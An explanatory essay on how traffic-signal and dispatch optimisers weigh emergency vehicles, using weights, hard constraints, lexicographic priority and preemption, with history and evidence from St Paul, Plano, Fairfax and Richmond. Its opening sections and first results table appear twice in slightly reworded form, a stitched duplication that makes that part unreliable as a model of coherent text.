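# Exception handling and human override in systems that optimise traffic, transport and dispatch

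## How an optimiser runs infrastructure and how it can be overruled

Much of the infrastructure that moves people runs on optimisation software. Programs time traffic lights, assign take-off slots, send ambulances to calls, plan school bus routes and operate driverless taxis. The designers of each program express its goal as a number, most often minutes of delay or money spent, and the program searches for the decisions that minimise it.

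The number rarely covers everything people care about. An exception is a situation that the normal rules or the stated goal do not handle correctly, such as an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest or a funeral procession that wants to stay together. Designers can write some exceptions into the software in advance. They can also let certain people and devices replace the software's decision, which is called an override.

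### One junction

At a crossing of two roads, A and B, only one road can have a green light at a time. Software that chooses which road to serve needs an objective function, which is the number it tries to minimise or maximise. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) lists the usual choices as average travel time, queue length, number of stops, and throughput (how many vehicles finish their trips in a given period). *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses the total delay of all vehicles approaching the junction. A vehicle's delay is the time at which it crosses minus the time at which it would have crossed on a free road.

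The choice of which number to optimise partly determines how much each person counts. If the software counts vehicles, a bus with forty passengers gets the same priority as a car with one.

Other requirements cannot be traded off. Crossing streams of traffic must never have green together, and a green must last long enough for a pedestrian to cross. These are constraints, conditions that every solution must meet even when meeting them makes the objective worse. For example, a program may not skip the yellow even if that would save a minute of total delay. The 2019 survey puts the yellow and all-red time between conflicting greens at 3 to 6 seconds.

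A penalty weight is the factor that says how much one kind of harm or delay counts against another. TRANSYT, a program that works out timings for whole networks of signals, adjusts them to bring a "Performance Index" to its minimum, and TRL Software's *TRANSYT Main Features* describes the weightings and penalties with which an engineer can favour a run of greens on a key route. The engineer never tells TRANSYT to give a particular road green at a particular moment. She changes what delay on that road is worth and lets the program work out the rest. (Controllers that learn by trial and error use a similar number, under the name of reward function.)

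### A heavier weight

Suppose twenty cars are approaching on A, and three cars and an ambulance on B. If A goes first, the four vehicles on B wait 30 seconds each, a total of 120 vehicle-seconds. If B goes first, the twenty cars on A wait 10 seconds each, a total of 200. The software counts the ambulance as one more vehicle, so it lets A go first and the ambulance waits. It is working as designed, because its designers asked for the smallest total delay.

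The mildest correction is to make the ambulance count for more. Write D for the delay of ordinary traffic, E for the delay of the ambulance and w for the ambulance's weight. The software then minimises

D + wE

Serving A first now costs 90 + 30w, and serving B first still costs 200. B goes first only if 30w is greater than 110, that is, if w exceeds about 3.7.

Enough small delays to other vehicles can still outweigh the ambulance's delay, however large its weight w. With w at 50, holding the ambulance for 30 seconds adds a weighted delay of 90 + 1,500 = 1,590, compared with 200 for helping it. But junctions are linked, and an unplanned green on B may disrupt the flow at several others. If helping the ambulance delays 160 vehicles across the network by 10 seconds each, the total is 1,600 and the ambulance has to wait. Nobody decided that ten seconds for each of 160 drivers should count for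 more than thirty for a patient; the threshold follows from a weight that someone picked, perhaps years earlier, with a different junction in mind.

Simulation can measure how much a weight helps the traffic it favours and who is worse off as a result. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control*, Illésová and Novák (2026) simulated an emergency vehicle on a main road with three junctions, under 30 random traffic patterns. Their weight is a reward for a green light on the main road, largest when the vehicle is due and smaller just before and after. The averages below are for an exact solver, with equal demand on the main road and the side streets.

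| Emergency weight | Emergency trip (simulation steps) | Ordinary delay (cumulative) | Average side-street queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 672 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 723 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 794 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 833 | 6.6 |
| 35, 50 and 75 | 17.9 | 833 | 6.6 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 adds only about 9 units of delay to ordinary traffic for each step it takes off the emergency trip, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds about 44. Above 20 nothing changes, presumably because the emergency vehicle already hardly stops (its average wait is down to 0.07 steps) and a green light cannot make it drive faster. I would not take this as evidence that large weights are harmless in general, because a corridor of three junctions has few places for delays to spread.

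## How an optimiser runs infrastructure and how it can be overruled

Optimisation software runs much of the infrastructure that moves people. It times traffic lights, assigns take-off slots, dispatches ambulances, plans school bus routes and operates driverless taxis. The designers of each program express its goal as a number, most often minutes of delay or money spent, and the program searches for the decisions that minimise it.

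The number rarely covers everything people care about. An exception is a situation that the normal rules or the stated goal do not handle correctly, such as an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest or a funeral procession that wants to stay together. Designers can write some exceptions into the software in advance. They can also let certain people and devices replace the software's decision, an action called an override.

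### One junction

At a crossing of two roads, A and B, only one road can have a green light at a time. Software that chooses which road to serve needs an objective function, which is the number it tries to minimise or maximise. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) lists the usual choices as average travel time, queue length, number of stops, and throughput (how many vehicles finish their trips in a given period). *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses total delay, summed over every vehicle approaching the junction. A vehicle's delay is how much later it crosses than it would have on a free road.

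The choice of which number to optimise partly determines how much weight each person gets. If the software counts vehicles, it gives a bus with forty passengers the same weight as a car with one.

Other requirements cannot be traded off. Crossing streams of traffic must never have a green light at the same time, and a green must last long enough for a pedestrian to cross. These are constraints, conditions that every solution must meet even if doing so worsens the objective. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* puts the yellow and all-red time between conflicting greens at 3 to 6 seconds, and a program may not skip the yellow even to save a minute of total delay.

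A penalty weight is the factor that says how much one kind of harm or delay counts against another. TRANSYT, a program that works out timings for whole networks of signals, adjusts them to bring a "Performance Index" to its minimum, and TRL Software's *TRANSYT Main Features* describes the weightings and penalties with which an engineer can favour a run of greens on a key route. The engineer changes what delay on that route is worth and lets the program work out the rest. (Controllers that learn by trial and error use a similar number, under the name of reward function.)

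### A heavier weight

Suppose twenty cars are approaching on A, and three cars and an ambulance on B. If A goes first, the four vehicles on B wait 30 seconds each, a total delay of 120 vehicle-seconds. If B goes first, the twenty cars on A wait 10 seconds each, a total of 200. The software counts the ambulance as one more vehicle, so it lets A go first and the ambulance waits. This is not a malfunction, because its designers built it to minimise total delay.

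The mildest correction is to make the ambulance count for more. Write D for the delay of ordinary traffic, E for the delay of the ambulance and w for the ambulance's weight. The software then minimises

D + wE

Serving A first now costs 90 + 30w, and serving B first still costs 200. B goes first only if 30w is greater than 110, that is, if w exceeds about 3.7.

However large the weight, enough small delays to other vehicles can still exceed it. If w is 50, holding the ambulance for 30 seconds adds 90 + 1,500 = 1,590 to the total weighted delay, compared with 200 for giving it a green. But junctions are linked, and an unplanned green on B may disrupt the flow at several others. If helping the ambulance delays 160 vehicles across the network by 10 seconds each, it adds 1,600, so the optimiser makes the ambulance wait. Nobody decided that ten seconds for each of 160 drivers should count for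 more than thirty seconds for a patient. The threshold follows from a weight that someone picked, perhaps years earlier and with a different junction in mind, and increasing w would raise the threshold without removing it.

Simulation can measure how much a weight helps the vehicle it favours and which other traffic it delays. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control*, Illésová and Novák (2026) simulated an emergency vehicle on a main road with three junctions, under 30 random traffic patterns. Their weight rewards a green light on the main road, most strongly at the moment the vehicle is due and less just before and after. The averages below are for an exact solver and equal demand on the main road and the side streets.

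| Emergency weight | Emergency trip (simulation steps) | Ordinary delay (cumulative) | Average side-street queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2 | 672 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 723 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 794 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 833 | 6.6 |
| 35, 50 and 75 | 17.9 | 833 | 6.6 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 adds about 9 units of ordinary delay for each step taken off the emergency trip, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds about 44. Above 20 nothing changes, presumably because the emergency vehicle's average wait is already down to 0.07 steps and a green light cannot make it drive faster. This is weak evidence that large weights are harmless in general, since disruption has few places to spread in a corridor of three junctions.

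Illésová and Novák also ran a controller that serves whichever road has the longer queue and has no information about emergency vehicles. It gave the lowest ordinary delay of any method they tried, about 600 under the same conditions. But when side-street traffic was heavy, the emergency vehicle did not reach the end of the corridor in 11 of 30 runs. It got through in every run of a second experiment with twice as much time, but an ambulance needs to arrive quickly.

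### A hard constraint

A designer who finds any price unacceptable can take the ambulance out of the objective and write a rule instead:

minimise D, subject to E = 0

No number of delayed cars can outweigh the rule that an ambulance must not wait. But when two ambulances approach on crossing roads, one of them has to wait, so no timing of the lights satisfies the rule. Engineers call such a problem infeasible. A single ambulance can also make the problem infeasible if it arrives just after the other road has turned green. The software cannot let the ambulance through immediately and also keep that green on long enough for people on foot to cross.

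The outcome depends on whether anyone prepared for this. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trouble in factory control, where disturbances or an inaccurate model can make the problem infeasible and leave the controller with no output. At the junction, the optimiser would have no answer in the very situation the rule was meant for.

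Gracia and colleagues remedy this by softening the constraint, so that the program may break the rule but incurs a penalty for doing so. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) explains that, if the penalty is large enough, the soft version gives the same answer as the hard one wherever the hard one has an answer. Where the hard version has none, the soft version still returns a decision, and one of the two ambulances waits a little. But this is D + wE again with a very large w, and someone has to establish in advance how large w must be.

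Another approach is to decide beforehand which constraints may be relaxed, and in what order. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm that follows such an order. If none of the permitted relaxations makes the problem solvable, the algorithm reports failure and exits, so some other device or person needs to have a response ready.

Designers often enforce physical safety constraints outside the optimiser. In the simulation by Illésová and Novák, the optimiser only requests a green. A separate supervisor grants the request once the current green has lasted four steps, and inserts one step of red in every direction before the change. Every controller in the comparison used the same supervisor, so even a weight of 75 could not shorten a green to less than four steps.

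### Strict priority

Between a price and an absolute rule lies an ordering. The software first finds the shortest ambulance delay that anything can achieve, and only then looks at everyone else:

first, E* = the smallest possible E

then, minimise D, subject to E = E*

This is called lexicographic optimisation, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters tie. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the general form for any number of ranked goals, in which each goal is optimised in turn while all the higher ones stay fixed at their best values. The method still works when two ambulances are on crossing roads. If E is the sum of their waits, the software makes the choice that minimises that sum, without considering which patient is worse off.

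Its weakness is that it accepts any delay to everyone lower in the order, including a full bus or a crowd waiting to cross, to save the ambulance a single second. The lower goals affect the choice only when plans tie exactly, which is rare when times are finely measured. A designer can loosen the second step, say by accepting any plan within two seconds of E*, but then has to justify that margin.

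Engineers often want to enforce strict priority with a single weighted sum, because standard solvers handle one objective at a time and a ranking requires solving a new problem for each goal. This is sometimes possible. If the ambulance's wait is measured in whole seconds and ordinary delay in the network cannot exceed 10,000 vehicle-seconds, then w = 10,001 is enough, because one second of ambulance time outweighs all the ordinary delay combined. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this method to send out repair crews. It multiplies completed repair time by a constant M large enough that no saving on routes can compensate for a lost repair, and recommends choosing the smallest M that does this. For longer rankings, *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives goal i out of m the weight B^(m−i),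 where B is a large constant, so three goals get weights of B², B and 1. B = 2 was enough in the cases tested there, but it may not be enough in others.

If waits can differ by any fraction of a second, no weight w always puts the ambulance first, because some gains to the ambulance will be so small that the cars' waits outweigh them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that weights equivalent to a strict order of priority do not exist in general. They can be constructed only under particular assumptions, for instance that the problem is linear or convex, or that each goal is either met or not met. If a supplier says "the ambulance always comes first", an agency therefore has reason to ask whether the software solves the goals in order or relies on a large weight.

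### A mode switch

A mode switch sets the objective aside for a while. It suspends the optimiser and runs a fixed procedure, as happens in preemption, which interrupts a signal's normal cycle for an emergency vehicle or a train. *LIDSA* (2026), a design for junctions that automated vehicles cross without lights, has a compact version. Let a be the approach with the emergency vehicle, and C(a) the set of approaches whose paths cross its path. Each approach b then receives a role R:

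R(b) = CLEAR, if b is a

R(b) = YIELD, if b is in C(a)

R(b) = CLEAR, for every other approach

The formula includes neither delay nor a weight, so nothing can outweigh the ambulance. Traffic on approaches that do not cross its path keeps moving. Buses cannot trigger the procedure, and in *LIDSA* they get priority only in ties.

The formula allows only one a. If emergency vehicles approached on two crossing roads, each would have to yield to the other, so a mode switch also needs a ranking. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US federal rulebook for signs and signals, provides one. According to roundabout-tech's *Part 4F: Steady (Stop-and-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, an unofficial copy of the relevant chapter, the recommended order is train, boat, fire engine or ambulance, police car, light rail, bus. This order doesn't settle which of two ambulances goes first.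 In Texas, a railway preemption always overrides one for an emergency vehicle, according to *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, a page from the state transport department (TxDOT).

Mode switches tend to go wrong when they start or end. If the detector misses an ambulance, the system keeps its normal objective and treats the ambulance like any other vehicle. After a successful switch, the queues that built up remain when the ambulance has gone, and the system has to go through recovery, the steps by which it returns to normal optimisation. *MPC-Based Emergency Vehicle-Centered Multi-Intersection Traffic Control* (2022) includes recovery in its design. The central unit receives notice of the vehicle some time ahead, picks a route and reduces the traffic along it. After the vehicle has left, traffic density has to return to its normal range within a set number of time steps.

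When a traffic signal's controller fails, the signal flashes. This is its fallback state, the mode a system enters when it cannot decide or loses contact. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), the current rule of California's transport department, requires a manual switch and a conflict monitor, a circuit that detects malfunctions, either of which can start the flashing. Each signal also needs an independent flasher, and the flashing must continue even if the controller and monitor are removed. Normally, drivers on the main road see flashing yellow and the others see flashing red, or everyone sees flashing red. For malfunctions, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends only flashing red on all sides.

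The monitor or a person at the switch may start flashing operation at any moment, but a scheduled change has to wait for a safe point in the cycle. Normal operation resumes only at the start of the main road's green, and after all-red flashing Caltrans recommends at least six seconds of steady red first. Flashing is safe in the narrow sense that it prevents conflicting greens, but it makes every driver at an all-red junction stop and doesn't help ambulances get through.

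### A human decision

The last form follows no formula. A police officer waves cars through a red light, or a control room operator changes the plan because of something she saw on a camera. People can act on facts that no sensor records and no designer foresaw, which is the main argument for letting them overrule the software.

They can also be slow, absent or wrong about what the machine is doing. The federal manual covers one small example. An officer escorting a parade or a funeral may see the light turn red and assume it is the ordinary cycle, which he has authority to ignore. But the light may have changed because a train is approaching a crossing just down the road. He has the same authority over the signal in both cases, so he could lead the procession onto the tracks. The manual therefore allows a special indication at the junction that shows the officer why the light changed.

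### Why urgency and social norms are hard to encode

All the formulas above take E and w as given, but the facts needed to set them often go unmeasured. *OCC-MP* (2024), a method that gives priority to fuller vehicles, relies on the automatic passenger counters that many buses carry. Cars have no such counters, so the method assumes an average where the number of people in a car is unknown. A car taking the driver's relative to hospital is then treated as an average car. Similarly, a signal can detect an ambulance but not the patient's condition.

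The same sensor reading can mean different things in different contexts. An ambulance may be racing to a stroke patient or returning to its station. The federal manual's ranking avoids this problem because it is based on how hard a vehicle is to stop or control, which depends less on context. That makes it sensible for avoiding collisions but crude as a measure of urgency, since a fire engine outranks a police car regardless of why each is on the road.

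People also disagree about the norm itself. When a signal switches to preemption, the manual permits it to shorten or omit the time pedestrians have to finish crossing, but never the yellow. A technical committee of the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD) recommended allowing this only for trains and for boats at movable bridges, because emergency vehicles and buses can generally slow down, stop or steer around a pedestrian. The 11th edition of the manual still permits it for any preemption. Whoever programs the signal has to enter a value for how many seconds of a pedestrian's safety margin an ambulance may use up, and engineers can't determine that value by measuring how long an elderly person takes to cross.

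Finally, a system that rewards urgency gives people a reason to fake it. In 2005 the United States made it a crime to sell an unauthorised person a device that changes traffic signals, with up to a year in prison, and for such a person to use one, with up to six months. The U.S. Code, in *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, exempts those acting for a public agency or an authorised company that provides services such as fire protection, policing, emergency medicine, transit or maintenance. The exemption depends on whom the user works for, which is fairly easy to check but doesn't establish whether a particular trip was urgent.

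### Questions to put to each case

Aircraft, school buses and robotaxis have other sensors and other laws, but the same five questions apply to every override.

1. Who may invoke it? At a junction this can be a paramedic with a transmitter, an officer at the switch or a circuit in the cabinet.
2. On what evidence? A radio signal proves that a transmitter is near. It does not prove that a patient is.
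3. What limits still hold? Preemption may take time from pedestrians, but the yellow keeps its full length.
4. How does it end? Someone has to specify the moment of return and what happens to the queues, as well as what the system does if a second emergency arrives before the first is over.
5. Who reviews it afterwards? The signal rules described above go into detail on the other four questions and do not name a reviewer. Without one, a badly chosen weight or a switch that people use too freely can stay in service until an accident draws attention to it.

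## Green lights for emergency vehicles

Police officers worked traffic signals by hand before the signals could run on their own. When Cleveland put up an electric signal in 1914, one of the first in the United States, an officer in a booth beside the junction changed the lights with a switch. Officers can still take over at many American signals, where the cabinet has a small locked panel with a switch and a push-button on a cord. An officer at a crash or outside a stadium can use these to hold a green until the queue clears. The controller normally still times the yellow and all-red intervals, so the officer chooses when the lights change but cannot skip either interval.

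Manual control needs a person at each junction, and a fire engine may cross ten junctions in five minutes. A button at the fire station partly solves this. *Traffic Control Signals and Hybrid Beacons for Emergency-Vehicle Access* (2009), a chapter of the federal manual, allows staff at a fire station or police headquarters to trigger a signal that lets emergency vehicles out onto a main road. The main road should then stay red for no more than one and a half times as long as the vehicle needs to get clear.

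Clearing a whole route is harder. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006) traces the idea to a 1929 engineering handbook, which suggested breaking a coordinated signal system into small units for "runs of fire apparatus". Some later systems stored a sequence of greens for each fire station and destination, which helped as long as the engine kept to the planned route. In the late 1960s manufacturers began to sell a lamp for the vehicle and a detector for the signal, which let drivers choose their own route. The best-known product was 3M's Opticom. St Paul, Minnesota, fitted such equipment at 28 junctions in 1969 and had it at 285 of its 308 junctions by 1976.

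### One preemption, step by step

Suppose a fire engine is coming along a main road, and the signal ahead has just turned green for the side street. The crew request a green light with a roof emitter that flashes infrared and comes on with their emergency lights.

A detector on the signal's arm picks up the flashes. In St Paul, it can detect them from as far as 2,300 feet away. St Paul's equipment accepts a request only after two seconds of continuous flashing, because vehicles turning among closely spaced parallel streets could otherwise trigger signals they would not reach. Plano, a suburb of Dallas, sets its range at about 1,600 feet and aims for at least 20 seconds between the request and the engine's arrival.

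If the side street has 5 seconds of its minimum green left, and the yellow and all-red take another 6, the main road turns green after 11 of those 20 seconds. That leaves 9 seconds for the cars in front of the engine to move. Cars leave a queue at roughly one every two seconds per lane, so four or five per lane get through. Morning queues at major junctions in Plano are typically 18 to 22 vehicles long. Fairfax County, Virginia, aims only to loosen the queue enough for drivers to move right and leave the left lane free.

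Pedestrians make the timing even tighter. Someone who has just stepped off the kerb to cross a 60-foot main road needs about 17 seconds at 3.5 feet per second, the walking speed American engineers usually assume. If the yellow and all-red follow that, the engine arrives before its signal turns green. The federal manual lets an agency cut the crossing time short, but Fairfax and Plano had chosen not to at the time of the Federal Highway Administration's visits, so a request there had to wait for the pedestrian phase to finish. According to the NCUTCD committee, the people most endangered by a shortened crossing include those who walk slowly, deaf people who may not hear the siren, and blind people who cannot see the signal change or tell how far away the vehicle is.

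The signal then holds the green until the emergency vehicle has cleared the junction or a timer runs out. Fairfax and Plano give a green only to the vehicle's own approach. St Paul also gives one to the opposite direction, but shows red arrows to drivers turning left, who would otherwise cut across the emergency vehicle's path. With light-based systems, a crew who park near a junction and leave the emitter running can hold the signal indefinitely, so workshops in Fairfax and Plano wired the emitter to switch off when the vehicle is in park or has its brake on.

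When the hold ends, the controller serves an exit phase that the engineer chose beforehand. The National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of the American Signal Timing Manual, explains that this phase usually serves a movement that the interruption delayed, such as the side street whose green ended early.

The last step is recovery, and it takes the longest. Neighbouring signals on a main road usually share a cycle length and a clock, so that cars released by one green reach the next signal while it is green too. Preemption leaves one signal out of step with the rest. If the cycle length is C seconds and the signal is d seconds behind, the controller can shorten its cycles until it has removed d seconds, or lengthen them until it has added C − d seconds, which puts the signal back in step exactly one cycle late.

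Suppose the cycle length C is 120 seconds and the signal is running late by d = 30 seconds. A controller that may shorten each cycle by up to 12 seconds needs three cycles, or five and a half minutes, to get back in step. A controller that may lengthen each cycle by up to 24 seconds has to add 90 seconds in total, which takes four cycles, or nine and a half minutes. It can also add all 90 seconds at once by holding the main road's green, which is quicker but keeps the side street waiting. These limits are illustrative, but the National Academies say a coordinated signal usually takes one to five cycles to get back in step.

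### Signal priority for buses

Some bus operators also used to preempt signals. They largely abandoned the practice because it disrupted coordination too often, and engineers developed signal priority instead. Under priority, the controller stays coordinated with neighbouring signals and makes small changes within the cycle, such as extending a green by a few seconds to let a bus through or ending the other road's green early.

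Buses and emergency vehicles can request green lights with the same equipment. In Fairfax, buses carry the same type of emitter as fire engines but use a low-priority setting. The controller grants their requests only under preset conditions, including that no emergency vehicle is requesting a green light. When the Virginia Department of Transportation tested the controller software in its workshop, it found that buses would have had the same precedence as fire engines. The software needed an upgrade before it could be used on the road.

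### Light, satellites and dispatch centres

Infrared detection needs a clear line of sight. Bends, bad weather and leaves can block it, and St Paul sends crews to trim branches and clean lenses every two years. Some places use microphones that respond to the siren, so visiting ambulances need no special equipment. But a siren can trigger the signal for the wrong approach.

Satellite-based systems avoid the line-of-sight problem. An onboard computer calculates the vehicle's position, heading and speed and sends a request to the signal by radio. FOX 17's *Device changes traffic signals for Plainfield Twp Fire units* describes one in Michigan, a modern version of Opticom, that sends its request from 3,000 to 5,000 feet away, depending on the speed of the road. This gives about a minute's warning, enough to clear a much longer queue than Plano's 20 seconds allows.

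Earlier warning can make side-street traffic wait needlessly, because a fire engine's arrival time is less certain when it is further away, and it may turn off or get stuck. If the controller received the expected arrival time, it could delay changing the lights until the right moment. However, according to the National Academies, the usual detector input is an electrical contact that is either open or closed, so a good estimate made in the vehicle may never reach the controller.

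In a third arrangement, the request comes from a traffic control centre. Dispatch software records which vehicles are on urgent calls, and a locator in each vehicle reports its position. When one of those vehicles enters a geofence, a zone drawn on a map around a junction, the centre changes the signal. A later Federal Highway Administration fact sheet favours this approach because it needs no dedicated equipment at the junction, and reports that San Jose, California, paid about $8 million less than it would have for roadside hardware covering fewer junctions. But if the link to the centre fails, the signals presumably run their ordinary cycle and the crew meet red lights.

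### Time saved and crashes avoided

Estimates of the time saved range from 6 to 45 seconds per signal. The highest is from Fairfax County and relies on the recollection of drivers at its busiest fire station, who told the Federal Highway Administration that they saved 30 to 45 seconds at a congested junction on U.S. 1, one of the worst places on their route.

Denver measured the effect over 90 days in 1978, in an area with three fire stations and 75 signals. Firefighters timed typical runs before and after installation. Response times fell by 14 to 23 percent, or about 70 seconds on a route with three to six signals (12 to 23 seconds per signal). But the firefighters were timing their own runs and knew the purpose of the test, and no comparison with unchanged routes is mentioned. The lowest and most recent estimate comes from a 2023 conference talk, cited in the fact sheet, in which average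 delay fell from 7 seconds per junction to 1.

Later documents also misreport old results. The fact sheet describes the Denver study as an evaluation "at six intersections", but six was only the largest number of signals on the route with the 70-second saving. Fairfax County (2018) went further in a slide presentation, which put Denver's percentages and 70-second saving under the heading of a study of preemption in Fairfax. Anyone who saw that slide would conclude that the saving had been measured on Fairfax's own roads.

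The evidence on crashes is weaker than the percentages suggest. In St Paul, crashes involving emergency vehicles fell 59 percent, from eight in 1967 to an average of 3.3 a year towards the end of a study that ran to 1976. The fact sheet cites the same 1977 study but gives 71 percent, perhaps because it counts crashes per emergency response and the number of responses was rising. Either way, the comparison starts from the worst year on record, after which some improvement was likely whatever the city did.

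The evidence from Plano is stronger. The city had seven emergency vehicle crashes at signalised junctions from 1981 to 1983, before it installed preemption. It had four in the following 20 years, even though its population grew from about 50,000 to more than 220,000. A fall that large is hard to attribute to chance, although vehicles and driver training also changed over those decades. In three of the four later crashes, the signal correctly showed red and a private driver failed to stop.

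Plano used part of its gain in speed to build fewer fire stations. Because engines travelled faster, each station could cover 7.5 square miles instead of the 5.6 originally planned, and the city ran 10 stations instead of 13. The city estimates that this saved about $9 million in construction and $7.5 million a year in running costs. This is a sensible use of the technology, but it makes residents' response times depend on the signals changing when they should.

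### Delay to other traffic

A single preemption usually does little harm. Virginia Tech researchers who evaluated the Fairfax corridor in 2003 found that preemptions lasted 25 seconds on average and that side-street queues normally cleared within a cycle afterwards. Nelson and Bullock (2000), in *Impact of Emergency Vehicle Preemption on Signalized Corridor Operation*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating four coordinated signals on a main road in Lafayette, Indiana. They tested seven emergency vehicle paths with one to three preemption requests. One request had a minimal effect on travel time. Several in close succession increased it more, in the worst case adding 20 to 30 seconds to the average trip along the main road.

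The number of green-light requests matters more than the length of each. The average signal in Plano gets one a day, but some near hospitals and fire stations get as many as 15, and at peak times traffic there can take 10 to 20 minutes to return to normal after a request. Some signals in the Las Vegas area have had as many as 400 in a week, or one every 25 minutes on average. If traffic took as long to recover there, it would be disrupted for much of the day.

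Simulations may also understate the disruption, because many leave out drivers pulling over. In *The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed*, Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues measured real traffic using location data from paratransit vehicles, which carry passengers with disabilities. Average speeds fell both on the crossing streets and in the emergency vehicle's direction, even though drivers going that way had a green light. Speeds also varied more than usual.

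The recovery strategy affects how long the disruption lasts. Since the recovery logic is in the controller's own software, researchers often connect a real controller to simulated traffic, as *Evaluation of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on the Route 7 Virginia Corridor* (1999) did for three signals. Obenberger (2007), in *Methodology to Assess Traffic Signal Transition Strategies Employed to Exit Preemption Control*, ran the controller software itself alongside a traffic simulator and compared four strategies. "Short" shortens the cycles, "long" lengthens them, "best way" does whichever of the two is quicker, and "hold" waits in one phase until the signal is back in step.

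| Traffic volume | Most effective | Least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Best way, long or hold | Short |
| 20% higher | Best way | Long and short |
| 40% higher | Best way, long or hold | Short |

It makes sense that "short" did poorly, since minimum greens and pedestrian times leave little to cut. The result for "long" is odder, because it was among the best strategies at two traffic volumes and among the worst at the one between them. Obenberger concludes that engineers should choose a strategy for the conditions at each signal, but few cities are likely to run a simulation for every junction. "Best way" looks like the safest default, because it was in the top group every time, and Nelson and Bullock found that a similar strategy, "smooth", did best in most of their scenarios. Neither result shows what to do on a road that is already jammed, and Obenberger left heavy congestion to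 later research. This gap matters in Fairfax, where the busiest corridors run close to capacity for much of the day.

Engineers can also study how preemption affects their own signals. *Enhancing Traffic Control Systems to Reduce Emissions and Fuel Consumption* (Nichols, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) proposed using the detailed event logs of modern controllers to measure how long each preemption lasts, how long the transition afterwards takes, and the sum of the two. The study illustrated these measures in a simulation of signals in Morgantown, West Virginia, and used real logs from Morgantown and Huntington to find faults in preemption on the street. A city should watch the total, because a 25-second preemption can be followed by eight minutes of recovery.

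Another option is to shorten the preemption. Many systems start it when the vehicle passes one fixed point and end it at a second. In *Strategy Analysis and Evaluation for Emergency Vehicle Preemption and Transit Signal Priority*, Guin, Roy and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed points with a trigger that uses live traffic data, and tested it in a simulation of a real road in Georgia. They aimed to start preemption just early enough to spare the emergency vehicle any avoidable delay, and to end it as soon as possible afterwards. They also trained a model to choose the trigger time when less live data is available. This model belongs with the machine-learning controllers discussed later.

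### Two requests at once

In 1972 a police car and a fire truck in St Paul collided in a fatal crash at a junction with preemption equipment. The city had fitted detectors only on the two main approaches to each junction, so a vehicle coming from the side could not request a green light and got no indication that another vehicle had one. After the crash, the mayor decided to equip every approach.

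Full coverage prevents two conflicting greens, but each driver still needs to know who has priority. St Paul uses confirmation lights to show this. The driver about to get the green sees a solid light next to the signal, while the driver on the crossing road sees a flashing one and must give way. Crews learn to read the lights in training. At all three places the Federal Highway Administration visited, drivers said the main lesson was to approach every junction as if the signal might not change for them.

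The controller also needs a rule for choosing between competing requests. The federal ranking puts trains first, for reasons the 1995 Fox River Grove collision illustrates, but it does not rank one ambulance above another. An obvious rule for ambulances is to serve the first request received. This is easy to build and avoids switching back and forth, but it favours the vehicle with the longer detection range or the clearer line of sight. An ambulance on a straight road gets priority over one hidden behind a bend, even if the hidden ambulance has the sicker patient.

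### Who may ask

In Fairfax and Plano, only fire and ambulance crews could preempt signals at the time of the federal study. Plano's police had never shown much interest. St Paul extended preemption to every police car, a far bigger commitment because its police answered 263,000 calls a year, against 26,000 for the fire and ambulance services combined. Police cars also start from anywhere and change route quickly, so their requests are harder to predict. St Paul's experience suggests that a city can let many more vehicles preempt signals than most do, though St Paul's signals mostly ran on 60-second cycles, which are easier to interrupt than the 180-second rush-hour cycles on U.S. 1 in Fairfax.

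Richmond, Virginia, is installing a green-light system that, unusually, excludes ambulances and police cars in its first phase. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) reported in August that ambulance officials were objecting. Fire trucks will get preemption and buses will get priority "under certain conditions", which the city has not specified. A city spokesperson attributed the exclusion to the available funding and the way the city is introducing the technology, and said that it could extend the system later, according to Mass Transit's *VA*. The city is matching a $1.9 million federal grant for the project and expects to finish the installation by next spring.

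Chip Decker, who runs the Richmond Ambulance Authority, says he would have included ambulances and sees no downside. Every extra vehicle does mean more interruptions, but cost seems a weak reason for leaving ambulances out. In the federal study's 2003 prices, an emitter cost $700 to $2,100 per vehicle, while the equipment at each junction cost $4,000 to $8,000. Richmond is buying a satellite-based system whose prices may differ, but the city still has to equip the junctions whichever vehicles use them.

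A likelier explanation is organisational, since an ambulance service in a separate authority may have had less say in the plans. In Plano the fire chief started the project, and the federal study found that progress at all three sites depended on a person or group willing to champion it. In Richmond, a bus may get a longer green while an ambulance with a cardiac patient waits at the same light. The ambulance crew still have their sirens and an alert that appears in drivers' navigation apps.

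Vehicles from other towns also need to be eligible, since ambulances from several towns often serve the same hospital. St Paul admits outside vehicles if their departments agree to train their crews and to waive any claim for damages arising from the system. Plano accepts any compatible emitter from the surrounding communities.

### False requests

That openness makes it harder to keep out unauthorised drivers. Around 2004, shops began to sell devices that claimed to change the lights for ordinary drivers, and Plano considered encrypting its requests. All of its emitters could send encrypted requests, but some of its detectors could not process them, and neighbouring towns would also have had to change their equipment. Until everyone has upgraded, a city must either keep accepting the older, less secure requests or reject those from some real ambulances.

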